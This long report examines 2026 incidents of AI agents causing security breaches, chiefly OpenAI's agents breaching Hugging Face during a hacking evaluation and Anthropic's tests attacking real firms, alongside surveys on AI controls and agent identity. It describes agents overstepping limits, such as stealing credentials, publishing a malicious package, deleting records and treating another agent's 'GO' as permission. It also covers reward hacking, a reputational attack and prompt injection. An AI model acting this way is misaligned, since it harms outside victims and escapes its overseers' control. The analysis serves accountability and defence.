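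OpenAI had an unusually good record of what its agents were doing and why, but nobody was reading it. One agent's reasoning described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", and others declined to take part because they judged it unethical.

The estimate of a day's warning is probably somewhat too high. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors to detect this kind of behaviour, so the version available in early July might have missed some of it. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it acts on it. On 27 June, people received an alert, investigated it correctly and let the run continue.

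The second finding was about the missing safeguards. OpenAI later tested how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the same instructions and surrounding software as in OpenAI's products. The company calls these experiments preliminary, but even a much smaller drop would matter. The result also weakens the case for having removed every safeguard. A filter that blocks hacking would ruin a hacking test, but the researchers who set up the evaluation could probably have kept an instruction to stay out of other people's systems.

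OpenAI could also have examined the tasks more closely. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be impossible. The models rarely gave up, and as they used more reasoning on a task, they became more likely to try things outside its limits. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. A hard test needs some unsolved tasks to measure progress, but OpenAI gave the agents enormous reasoning budgets and no acceptable way to report that a task was broken.

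Training had made this worse. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for solving tasks in ways it never intended, including getting round restrictions, and such behaviour became more common as training went on. The training staff had unintentionally taught the models to break rules through the tasks and scoring they chose. OpenAI now says it will reward models for stopping safely when a task can't be done.

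### Whose failing it was

Anscombe calls the incident "a human failing to control the AI agents involved", arguing that people did not fully define the task's boundaries or the acceptable methods, and that they allowed agents with different tasks to cooperate. The last claim isn't quite right, because OpenAI had not enabled communication between many of these agents. Anscombe's main point still holds, because OpenAI relied on a restriction that didn't work, and the people who saw it fail did not get the tests stopped.

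OpenAI's speakers at Black Hat, researcher Eric Wallace and security engineer Michael Dalton, drew a different lesson. They called the incident a "watershed moment" and urged organisations to invest in automated defence, IANS reported. Dalton asked whether companies could find and fix their own vulnerabilities before an attacker found them. Hugging Face's experience supports this advice, since its AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, whereas OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the tests.

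By late August OpenAI's position was closer to Anscombe's. It blamed both misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers did not intend, and "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs". OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". Only the second wording admits fault, and that difference would matter to a court considering negligence.

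These explanations can all be true. The models behaved badly, people failed to stop them, and better automated defences would have limited the damage. Anscombe likewise writes that the two conclusions "don't exclude each other", because companies must both control their own agents and prepare for criminals who deliberately run agents without controls.

The three readings assign the work to different people. Under Anscombe's, it falls to whoever sets an agent's task and limits. The August reading adds the staff who train the model and the managers who are supposed to pass warnings on. Under the lesson from the conference, the work falls mostly to everybody else, including companies like Hugging Face that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. That lesson is good advice for a security team but a weak answer to who was accountable for this breach. If it were the only lesson anyone took, OpenAI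 could go on testing as before while other companies paid for stronger defences.

OpenAI can't use misaligned models as an excuse either, since it was both their developer and their deployer.

Anscombe ends by warning companies deploying AI that agents working together may influence one another and change the task a person originally set. In an example OpenAI published, one agent paused because its task did not cover real systems at Hugging Face. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

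The same thing could happen in an ordinary office. Suppose the wholesaler from the earlier example adds a second agent to pay refunds. The inbox agent writes in the customer's file that the new bank account is approved, and the refund agent sends the money. Each agent has roughly followed its instructions, but no person has approved anything. The company needs a rule that one agent's message never counts as permission for another, and someone responsible for checking that the agents follow it.

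### Who may now stop a run

OpenAI's new rules deal with the decisions that went wrong in June and July. The company promised clearer criteria for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its monitors now feed a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. At any hour, the most severe alerts page people who may end the experiment.

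The most useful change is that OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. Under the new rule, thinking "this is probably just the test" would not be enough reason to let it continue.

The rule would also have helped on 19 July, if the company had applied it to that alert. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. Notification and decision could together take an hour, which is still much less than the roughly 13 hours the agents needed to get from one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers. An hour would be far too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in seconds. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe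 cases.

Much depends on what counts as severe. OpenAI was still working out the criteria in August, and the responders on 27 June might have classed their alert as milder. The published plans also don't give the job titles of the people who can stop a run or approve a restart. Staff may know the titles by now, but publishing them would help a regulator or another victim know whom to ask, and would make it harder for the company to blame "the process" next time.

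OpenAI has already borne some consequences. It paused part of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to security and safety work. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted more, and asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI did not mention consequences for any individual in either of its August publications. An absence of consequences may be fair for the on-call staff, who were working under vague rules, but it is less obviously fair for the executives who received the emails.

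### How far to trust the record

Most of what is known about the decisions inside OpenAI comes from the company itself. It had good reasons to be open, because Hugging Face held its own evidence and state attorneys general were asking for documents, but also to choose its words carefully. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked key findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Forlini pointed out that the technical report leaves out the researchers' exact instructions to the agents, which would help settle Anscombe's complaint about unclear boundaries.

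The best outside check is the investigation by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting and editing choices.

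But their job was to study the agents, not the events in May or OpenAI's own investigation. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims. So the evidence about what the agents did is much stronger than the evidence about who at OpenAI knew what. The newspaper reports on employees' warnings provide some of the missing evidence, but they rely on anonymous sources and on emails that the public hasn't seen.

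This is also a single case, and it is unusual in that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test with the safeguards off, which hardly any other company does. The human mistakes look much more ordinary. In most large organisations, somebody has ignored an alert, or fixed the broken part and restarted without asking the colleague who had seen the problem before.

The largest gap in the record still concerns 27 June. OpenAI has published the decision to let the run continue, but not the reasons for it or whether anyone senior heard about it before the outage. Investigators working at a company's invitation can only ask for internal messages about such a decision, whereas a court can order the company to hand them over.

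## Other incidents in which AI agents caused security failures

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had breached Hugging Face, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its own test records for similar incidents. It had found three by the next day and later found a fourth. None involved hundreds of agents working together, as the Hugging Face breach did, but people made much the same mistakes. Other incidents that became public in 2026, involving a gym's waiting list and a deleted database, are a better guide to what an ordinary company or customer might face.

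### Anthropic's tests reached real companies

Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A contractor, Irregular, had built the exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines online, which neither company noticed until July.

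The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional target that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Each time it recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In a later assessment, Anthropic said the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July statement did not mention.

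During a test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. PyPI, which had no part in the test, stopped the spread when its automatic checks removed the package.

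In the third case, an unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record, however, it usually carried on attacking. The fourth case dates from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered 141,006 test runs. It found nothing else as serious in a wider search of about 481 million records.

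Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It has since notified everyone affected. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for telling the victims, but the earliest case dated from April, and the search began only because OpenAI had disclosed its own failure.

Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, made that point in a letter to Anthropic on 2 September. He also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the test environments' network logs. That is a good question because Anthropic called its approach a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for causes without punishing anyone. Such reviews encourage staff to speak openly, and Anthropic did not use this one to shift the blame to Irregular. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were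 ours alone". But a company can accept responsibility as a whole without saying who should have checked that the machines were offline.

Anthropic also withdrew its July claim that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It had based that claim on Claude's apparent belief that it was in a simulation. The later assessment found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. The July explanation mainly implicated the people who set up the tests, but the later findings also implicate the people who trained the models, and Irregular was not involved in the training.

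The controls Anthropic lacked closely resemble those OpenAI lacked. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. It now asks outside testers to verify before every test that the sandbox is sealed, to state which systems are off limits, and to run a monitor that can end the test.

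Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But a separate monitor that reviews the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI case, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor relied on that description. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's estimate that its own monitoring would have given a day's warning.

Other organisations soon reported similar incidents. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an outside company during a test, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Information Age reported that a misconfiguration had given the model internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Claude Mythos 5 had created fake online identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the model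 internet access for that test.

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they "do not establish an industry pattern". That was fair at the time, but with the Meta and institute cases added, the Hugging Face case no longer seems like a one-off, at least among tests that run hacking tasks with the usual safeguards off.

### The gym's waiting list

The user in the Australian gym-booking case was Andrew Bird, who lives in Melbourne and runs an AI company. His agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects an AI model to a person's email, calendar and other accounts. The incident happened in April, four months before the story became public, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which reprints a BBC report.

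Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Bird up to third. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the gym's software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, but it did stop users from booking or joining a list on somebody else's behalf, so the agent could not undo the cancellation.

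Accounts differ on whether the agent cancelled the reservation before or after Bird asked to move up. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature allowed. If that request came before the cancellation, Bird bears more of the responsibility. Even so, someone who asks a human assistant to get them to the front of a queue expects the assistant to phone the gym, not cross out another customer's name.

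Bird then had the agent write to the software's supplier about the flaw. Nobody appears to have told the person who lost their place. Bird had only that person's user number, so the supplier or the gym could have told them much more easily. The supplier told ABC News that it doesn't discuss specific security matters.

The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest, since it consists mainly of Bird's account and the agent's messages. Bird sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious, and he has since deleted his blog post about the incident and declined to speak to the BBC. The Australian Signals Directorate's notice about the case relied on the ABC's report. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, whereas Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says only that the agent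 "allegedly" hacked the system. The second wording is safer, though the story is plausible because a missing check of this kind is an ordinary programming mistake.

The Directorate's advice that individuals give agents only low-risk tasks would not have helped here, because booking a pilates class looks like a very low-risk task. The Directorate also recommends that a person approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users. That would have given Bird the chance to refuse.

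### Agents that had permission

In most of the tests and at the gym, agents got into systems or changed records that they should have left alone. An agent in an office can do just as much damage with access that someone gave it. For example, the coding agent in Ben Hanson's Black Hat talk had permission to delete the database and backups that it destroyed. Requiring a person to confirm deletions would have helped, as would keeping a backup that the agent's login could not access.

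Consumers have had similar losses. *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, reports that OpenClaw deleted users' emails and files from their hard drives. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is more useful for identifying the problem than for proving the details.

In The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said of the tool and its security, "It's simply not done yet". That is honest, but it leaves the risk with whoever installs the software. If an employer connects unfinished software to its files, someone there should be able to explain that choice.

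Outages can grow in the same way, usually faster when an agent is making the mistakes than when a tired engineer is. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing technology company Starkey, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make matters worse by acting on it.

### Five questions about each case

| Case | Who set the task? | Which control was missing? | Who detected the failure? | Who told the victim? | Who bore the cost? |
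|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Monitoring of the tests | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced it to its own models | Hugging Face already knew of the breach; OpenAI identified itself as the source | Hugging Face, and OpenAI through paused work |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic, using tests built by Irregular | A working block on internet access, and live monitoring | Anthropic, in later reviews | Anthropic | The organisations attacked, with some help from Anthropic |
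| Gym waiting list | Andrew Bird | A check on who may cancel a reservation | Bird, from the agent's message | Apparently nobody | The customer who lost their place |
| Deleted database | Probably the company's own staff | Confirmation before deletion, and protected backups | Unclear | The company was itself the victim; unclear whether it told customers | The company, and possibly its customers |
| OpenClaw deletions | Probably the users | Probably confirmation before deletion | Probably the users | The users were themselves the victims | The users |

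The Hugging Face intrusion was exceptional in its scale, in the cooperation between agents and in their use of a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic stressed that its own models had instead gone through an open path. That makes its models look less alarming, but it reflects worse on the company's precautions. A connection that someone forgot to close is also a much more common problem in business than an unknown flaw.

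Hugging Face was also unusual in detecting the breach itself. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, and the gym customer had little way of knowing why their name had vanished. Such victims depend on the deployer to look for the damage and admit to it. Large AI companies have staff for this and face questions from reporters and politicians. Bird had no such staff, and the press reported the gym case only four months later. The customer who lost their place apparently never got an explanation.

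When an agent destroys its owner's data, the people who gave it access bear the loss, so they have a strong reason to be more careful next time. But the deployer may lose nothing when an agent harms a third party, unless they are held legally responsible. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) considers whether US computer crime law could apply to the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

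Sometimes a victim can't tell whose agent caused the harm. Willison (2026) wrote in February about an agent that had publicly attacked a software developer's reputation to pressure them into accepting its code. The agent's operator was anonymous at first, so the developer had nobody to complain to. The operator later came forward, but Willison noted doubts about whether the agent had acted on its own.

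### The agent's own error or an attacker's trick

The agents in the table carried out their deployers' tasks in harmful ways, and none of the failures needed an outside attacker. OpenClaw has also been vulnerable to manipulation by outsiders. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, describes how the researcher Matvey Kukuy emailed a prompt injection to an OpenClaw agent, which acted on it immediately. The OECD entry also records a flaw that let malicious websites take control of people's agents.

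Even when a thief sends the email, the deployer, much like the wholesaler, has chosen to let an agent with access to private files read messages from strangers. If there is no thief, the only others the deployer can blame are its suppliers.

The victim of an intrusion may not be able to tell whether it came from a criminal or from another company's AI agent. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew that it came from another company's test. A victim that assumes a criminal is responsible may never ask which company's agent it was, and a deployer that hasn't checked its own records can't correct the mistake.

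### How often this happens

These cases can't be used to estimate how often AI agents cause security failures. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The UK institute logged 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs, according to The Next Web, or roughly one for every six runs. The figures count different things, and most of Anthropic's runs may never have had a way onto the internet, whereas the institute deliberately provided one. Neither figure applies to an office agent that has its normal safeguards and isn't trying to hack anything.

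The public also sees only the incidents that someone chose to disclose. AI companies may disclose them partly because a dangerous model also looks impressive. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the disclosures were necessary but had also been "highly effective hype marketing". Kay's employer sells protection against breaches, so it also benefits from the publicity. A small firm whose agent deletes its customer list has no such reason to disclose the incident and would probably prefer that its customers not find out.

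## Surveys and usage data on AI adoption and security controls

Surveys reach organisations that the documented cases miss, because a firm that would never announce an incident may still fill in a questionnaire. But most pollsters have asked about AI adoption and security controls only once, so few surveys can show whether adoption is outpacing controls.

### Two ways to measure the gap

Suppose that 40 of 100 firms use AI agents, and 20 of those 40 have proper controls. A year later, 60 of the firms use agents, and 36 of those 60 have proper controls. The share of agent-using firms with proper controls has risen from 50% to 60%, but the number without them has also risen, from 20 to 24.

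The number of firms with agents grew by 50% and the number with controls grew by 80%, so controls are catching up when measured as a percentage of firms with agents. But the number of unprotected firms also rose, which supports the view that controls are falling behind. The total harm probably depends more on that number than on the percentage, because a customer of an unprotected firm can still lose a refund to a thief however many other firms have controls.

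Forty of the 60 firms would have needed controls for the number of unprotected firms to stay at 20. When adoption grows by half, the share of users without controls has to fall by a third to keep their number steady, which is difficult when a technology spreads quickly. Even if firms managed this, they could be giving each agent far more access than before, and neither measure would show it.

The surveyed population also has to stay the same for results to be comparable across years. If a pollster asks 100 banks one year and 100 restaurants the next, the share with security controls may fall even if no firm has dropped any.

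### How many organisations use AI

The best US figures come from a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to May 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the latest figure at 25.0% and reports that 28.2% expect to use AI within six months. If use began near 17%, it grew by almost half within a year, about as fast as in the invented example.

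Older Census figures aren't comparable with the figures in that trend, because until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". It now covers "any business function", so a firm that uses AI only to draft emails also counts.

The Census Bureau doesn't sell security products, and its survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, though only about 10% responded between November 2025 and February 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that about 57% of businesses with AI use it in only one to three functions, such as marketing or IT, and that the most common task for generative AI is writing or editing. That task doesn't require an agent with a login, so the 25% probably includes many businesses whose AI has never accessed a customer record.

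Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. The abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms use it, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. This partly explains why surveys of workers produce higher numbers. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of US employees said in August that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, while 49% said their organisation had integrated AI. In a comparison by the Federal Reserve (2026), estimates of adoption ranged from 18% to 78%, depending on who was surveyed and how the responses were weighted.

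Figures for agents are much weaker. Microsoft's research found that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents in daily operations, according to ITPro's *Observability will be key to agentic AI safety, says Microsoft Security exec* (2026). Microsoft sells tools for managing agents, and the Fortune 500 includes only the largest US companies by revenue. A company with one agent that sorts meeting notes could count the same as a company with thousands that move money. The figure is fairly good evidence that most very large companies have tried agents, but it gives little idea of how much those agents can do.

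### Surveys that asked twice

IBM's latest annual report on data breaches, for which the Ponemon Institute did the fieldwork, covered 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Five of the six AI controls that Ponemon asked about in both 2025 and 2026 became less common, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). Strict approval before AI goes into use, the most common of the six, fell from 45% of organisations to 38%. Only adversarial testing, in which testers attack a company's AI to find its weaknesses, became more common. Meanwhile, the share of organisations with a security incident involving an AI model or application rose from 13% to 21%.

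This is the best evidence that controls are falling behind, because Ponemon asked the same questions a year apart. But it recruits different organisations each year, does not choose them at random, and includes only those that have had a breach. The five declines, of five to seven points each, are not independent of one another, because a slightly less careful set of companies would lower all five.

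IBM reported that 68% of the organisations lacked a policy for governing AI, up from 63%. The increase is less discouraging than it looks because the total includes organisations still writing a policy, which rose from 22% to 33%, while those with no policy fell from 41% to 35%. The share with a finished policy fell from 37% to 32%, but organisations now writing one may have it in place by next year.

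IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls on their AI. In the 2026 report, the figures were 21% and 92%. As in the invented example, the share of breached organisations without proper access controls fell slightly, but the share of all organisations studied that had both an AI breach and no proper access controls rose from about 13% to about 19%. A high rate of missing controls is unsurprising among organisations that had already suffered an AI breach. Among all 602 organisations studied, 40% applied access controls to their AI models and data.

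ISACA, a professional body for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, polled 3,029 professionals in 2025. It found that 81% believed employees at their organisation used AI, whether or not the employer permitted it, and that 28% of organisations had a formal AI policy, according to KBI.Media's *New ISACA Research* (2025). A year later, in a poll of more than 3,400 people, 90% reported that staff used AI and 38% reported a formal, comprehensive policy, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026).

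Use rose by nine points and policies by ten, so the gap between them shrank from 53 points to 52. ISACA (2026) had headlined a preview of the same poll with the claim that organisations were "deploying AI faster than they can govern it". That may have been true in earlier years, and the gap is still very wide, but the poll figures don't show it growing.

These figures don't show that companies are safe either. Once 90% of organisations use AI, adoption can barely rise further, so the share with policies will seem to catch up even if each organisation gives its AI more access every month. Having a policy also doesn't ensure safe practice. The wholesaler in the earlier example could have had an excellent policy and still connected its agent through the sales manager's account.

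Gallup's figures are useful because Gallup doesn't sell security software. Tech.co's *Poll* reports that in November 2025, 26% of US employees said their company had outlined a clear AI strategy to them, up from 15% about a year and a half earlier. The figure was still 26% in August 2026, while the share of employees using AI at least a few times a week rose from 26% to 32% over the same nine months. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that the share who said their organisation had integrated AI rose from 41% to 47% in one quarter. It then rose to 49%.

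On these measures, adoption did outpace planning. But a plan for integrating AI may be mostly about sales targets, and employees don't always know what their employer has decided. One in five could not say whether their employer had integrated AI. Repeating a question Gallup asked in mid-2025 would be a much fairer test. Gallup found then that 30% of employees worked somewhere with guidelines or formal policies on using AI, 14 points fewer than said their organisation was integrating it.

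| Measure | Earlier | Later | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% (2025) | 38% (2026) | IBM, from ComplexDiscovery |
| Technology for governing AI | 39% (2025) | 33% (2026) | IBM, from ComplexDiscovery |
| AI governance framework | 39% (2025) | 33% (2026) | IBM, from ComplexDiscovery |
| Training employees on AI risks | 36% (2025) | 30% (2026) | IBM, from ComplexDiscovery |
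| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% (2025) | 29% (2026) | IBM, from ComplexDiscovery |
| Adversarial testing | 22% (2025) | 25% (2026) | IBM, from ComplexDiscovery |
| Formal AI policy | 28% (2025) | 38% (2026) | ISACA |
| AI training for all employees | 22% (2025) | 33% (2026) | ISACA |
| Clear AI plan communicated to employees | 26% (November 2025) | 26% (August 2026) | Gallup |

The IBM and ISACA surveys differ even on training, which fell by six points in one and rose by eleven in the other. IBM's respondents had all just been through a breach, and ISACA's work in the departments that write policies and run training, so neither group is typical. In both surveys, no measure in the table reached half of respondents in either year. The results therefore support the claim that most organisations lack basic controls on AI better than the claim that they are falling further behind.

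### Stopping a system and naming who answers for it

In an ISACA survey, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026) reported that another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed.

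A "don't know" answer is ambiguous, since an auditor may not know how to stop a system that an engineer at the same company could switch off in a minute. Not knowing can still cause delay, because the person who notices a problem is often not the person who runs the system. Even OpenAI took hours to begin stopping its runs on 19 July, and an ordinary company that has never practised may well take longer.

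Among ISACA's 681 European respondents, 21% said they could halt a system within half an hour, according to Compare the Cloud (2026). On the question closest to Anscombe's point, who would be accountable if an AI system caused harm, 20% could not identify anyone, which is worrying for people whose profession is governance. About four in five had an answer, but those answers may be less reliable than they seem, because a respondent can name the head of IT without the head of IT having agreed to be accountable, and two colleagues at one company might name different people.

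Respondents were less sure that their organisation could investigate a serious AI failure and explain it to its leaders or a regulator. Only 42% were confident of this, and 11% were completely confident. Some organisations have therefore probably named a person to answer for a failure who would be unable to explain it. The question also covered AI systems in general, so a company with one executive in charge of AI could answer it favourably and still have dozens of agents whose permissions nobody has reviewed.

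### Telling an agent from a person

After the theft in the wholesaler example, the log showed only that the sales manager had changed the bank details. This problem seems to be common. A June research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure cloud computing, reported that 43% of organisations use shared accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under a person's identity. It also reported that 52% said agents sometimes or often inherit access meant for people or other systems, and 68% could not reliably tell an agent's activity from a person's in their logs. Stojan (2026) describes the note in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, an outside contribution to VentureBeat.

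The exact percentages in the Alliance's note are not very reliable, because it pools vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods. The Alliance also described the note as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. IBM's study is more reliable and has similar results, with 46% of breached organisations securing the credentials of machines and agents in their AI workflows.

Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and online fraud, studies AI agents that visit its customers' websites. In its report for the third quarter of 2026, the company found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented, according to Stojan.

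An agent can show a website who operates it by adding a cryptographic signature to its requests. Operators can also publish the internet addresses their agents use, as Arkose Labs explains. Many agents use neither method because they open a browser and fill in the same login form that people use. The 97.7% figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly all agents were hiding something, and Arkose itself judged these agents harmless.

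That judgement is also the figure's main weakness. Arkose uses the technology it sells to decide from an agent's behaviour whether it is legitimate, and the data comes from its own customers. It classed 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots. Together the two figures imply that about three in four agent visits were both legitimate and unidentified. A shop that blocked every agent it couldn't identify would turn away a lot of customers.

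The 97.7% figure overstates the accountability gap. When an agent logs in to a customer's account, the business can identify that customer and ask them what happened. It still may not be able to tell whether the customer or the agent chose to do the damage. In the gym case, the agent's own messages gave some evidence of this, but a website's operator won't have such messages unless the customer shares them.

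Arkose surveyed 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI in February 2026. Only 26% were very confident they could definitively prove that an AI agent had caused a security or fraud incident, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *97% of Enterprises Expect a Major AI Agent Security Incident*. Most organisations (57%) had no formal governance controls for agents, but 88% expected to have defined or mature ones within three years.

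The wording sets a high bar, so the other 74% would include anyone who was fairly confident or could show that an agent was the likely cause. In an earlier study by Arkose Labs, 98% of companies were confident they could tell people and AI agents apart, and 71% said it was critical to develop that ability urgently. Many companies must have given both answers. Arkose could have used the 98% to argue that the problem was largely solved, but it had little reason to because it sells the solution.

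Arkose Labs gives its 2026 survey a margin of error of 5.6 points, which is correct for a random sample of 300. But the respondents came from large companies, many of them in the Fortune 500 and with more than $1 billion in annual revenue (Arkose Labs, 2026). Small firms would probably do worse because they have fewer specialists to investigate an incident.

### Claims about speed from a single survey

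Several of these organisations said that AI was outpacing security before they had two measurements to compare. IBM wrote in a July 2025 press release that AI adoption was "greatly outpacing AI security and governance", and said in the same release that this was the first year it had studied the subject. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) and Strata Identity, a company that sells identity software, presented their survey with the message that agents were multiplying faster than security frameworks could adapt. Stevenson wrote for Arkose that the technology "outran the controls".

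Combining different answers into one figure can also make a problem look bigger. DigiCert's *AI Trust Outlook* (2026) states that 78% of organisations had experienced AI-related security incidents or identified AI-related vulnerabilities. That figure includes both companies that lost customer data and companies that found a weakness and quickly fixed it, even though the latter have shown that their controls work. DigiCert sells digital certificates, which are used to prove the identity of websites, devices and software.

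The surveys also measure different things under similar names. Stevenson defines agents as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and act. ISACA asked about "AI systems", and IBM's incident figures cover any AI model or application, so both could include chatbots that cannot act. The low scores in those two surveys may be mostly about chatbots, and controls on agents could be better or worse.

Surveys can also be biased in the other direction, because respondents can't report agents they don't know about, and employees often adopt AI without asking. In IBM's study, the share of organisations with a security incident involving unapproved AI tools rose from 20% to 43% in a year, though some of that rise may reflect better detection or a different sample. A security manager who believes the company has five agents, all with controls, may be unaware of others. Unapproved tools are also the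 least likely to have an owner, a separate login or anyone monitoring them.

In Arkose's February 2026 survey of 300 people, 97% expected a material security or fraud incident driven by AI agents within 12 months, and 49% expected one within six. The six-month period ended in August 2026, and the 12-month period ends in February 2027. Arkose could then check these predictions by asking the same people how many incidents they had.

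## Experiments and technical demonstrations

In ISACA's survey, most respondents could name someone who would answer for harm caused by an AI system. In Arkose's, only a quarter were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. Since 2025, researchers have more directly tested two things a survey can't: whether the named person could have prevented the harm, and whether better records would have provided the proof. They often used made-up tasks, and one important test was done to support a change to a product.

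### How a login can hide the agent

The wholesaler's log recorded the 2:14 a.m. change as the sales manager's because the agent had used the manager's token, which didn't distinguish the manager from a program acting for them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains common standards for logging in, told the US standards agency NIST that people across industries now lend agents their passwords, keys and session cookies. The foundation wrote that if such an agent does something unauthorised, investigators can't determine whether the person or the agent was responsible.

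A change made in the middle of the night used to be a clue that an account had been hacked. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) quotes Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint, who said that a hacker using an employee's AI account is harder to spot because security teams expect agents to work at odd hours.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes impersonation, in which the agent appears to be the user, from delegation, in which the token identifies both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it. With delegation, the wholesaler's log would have shown the inbox agent acting on behalf of the sales manager.

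Companies often do without this because the usual tools make it awkward. OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use an account on another service without the password, works well when a person has just clicked "allow", but an agent may act hours later and call several services in a row. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, developers who apply OAuth unchanged either reuse the person's token or give the agent a permanent key with broad permissions, and both destroy the record of who did what.

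Putting two names in a token doesn't limit what the agent can do. Suppose the inbox agent passes a job to a second agent, which passes it to a third. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the token can list the whole chain while the third agent still has all of the first agent's permissions. Each handover should reduce the permissions, and something other than the agents has to enforce that.

### What an adequate record contains

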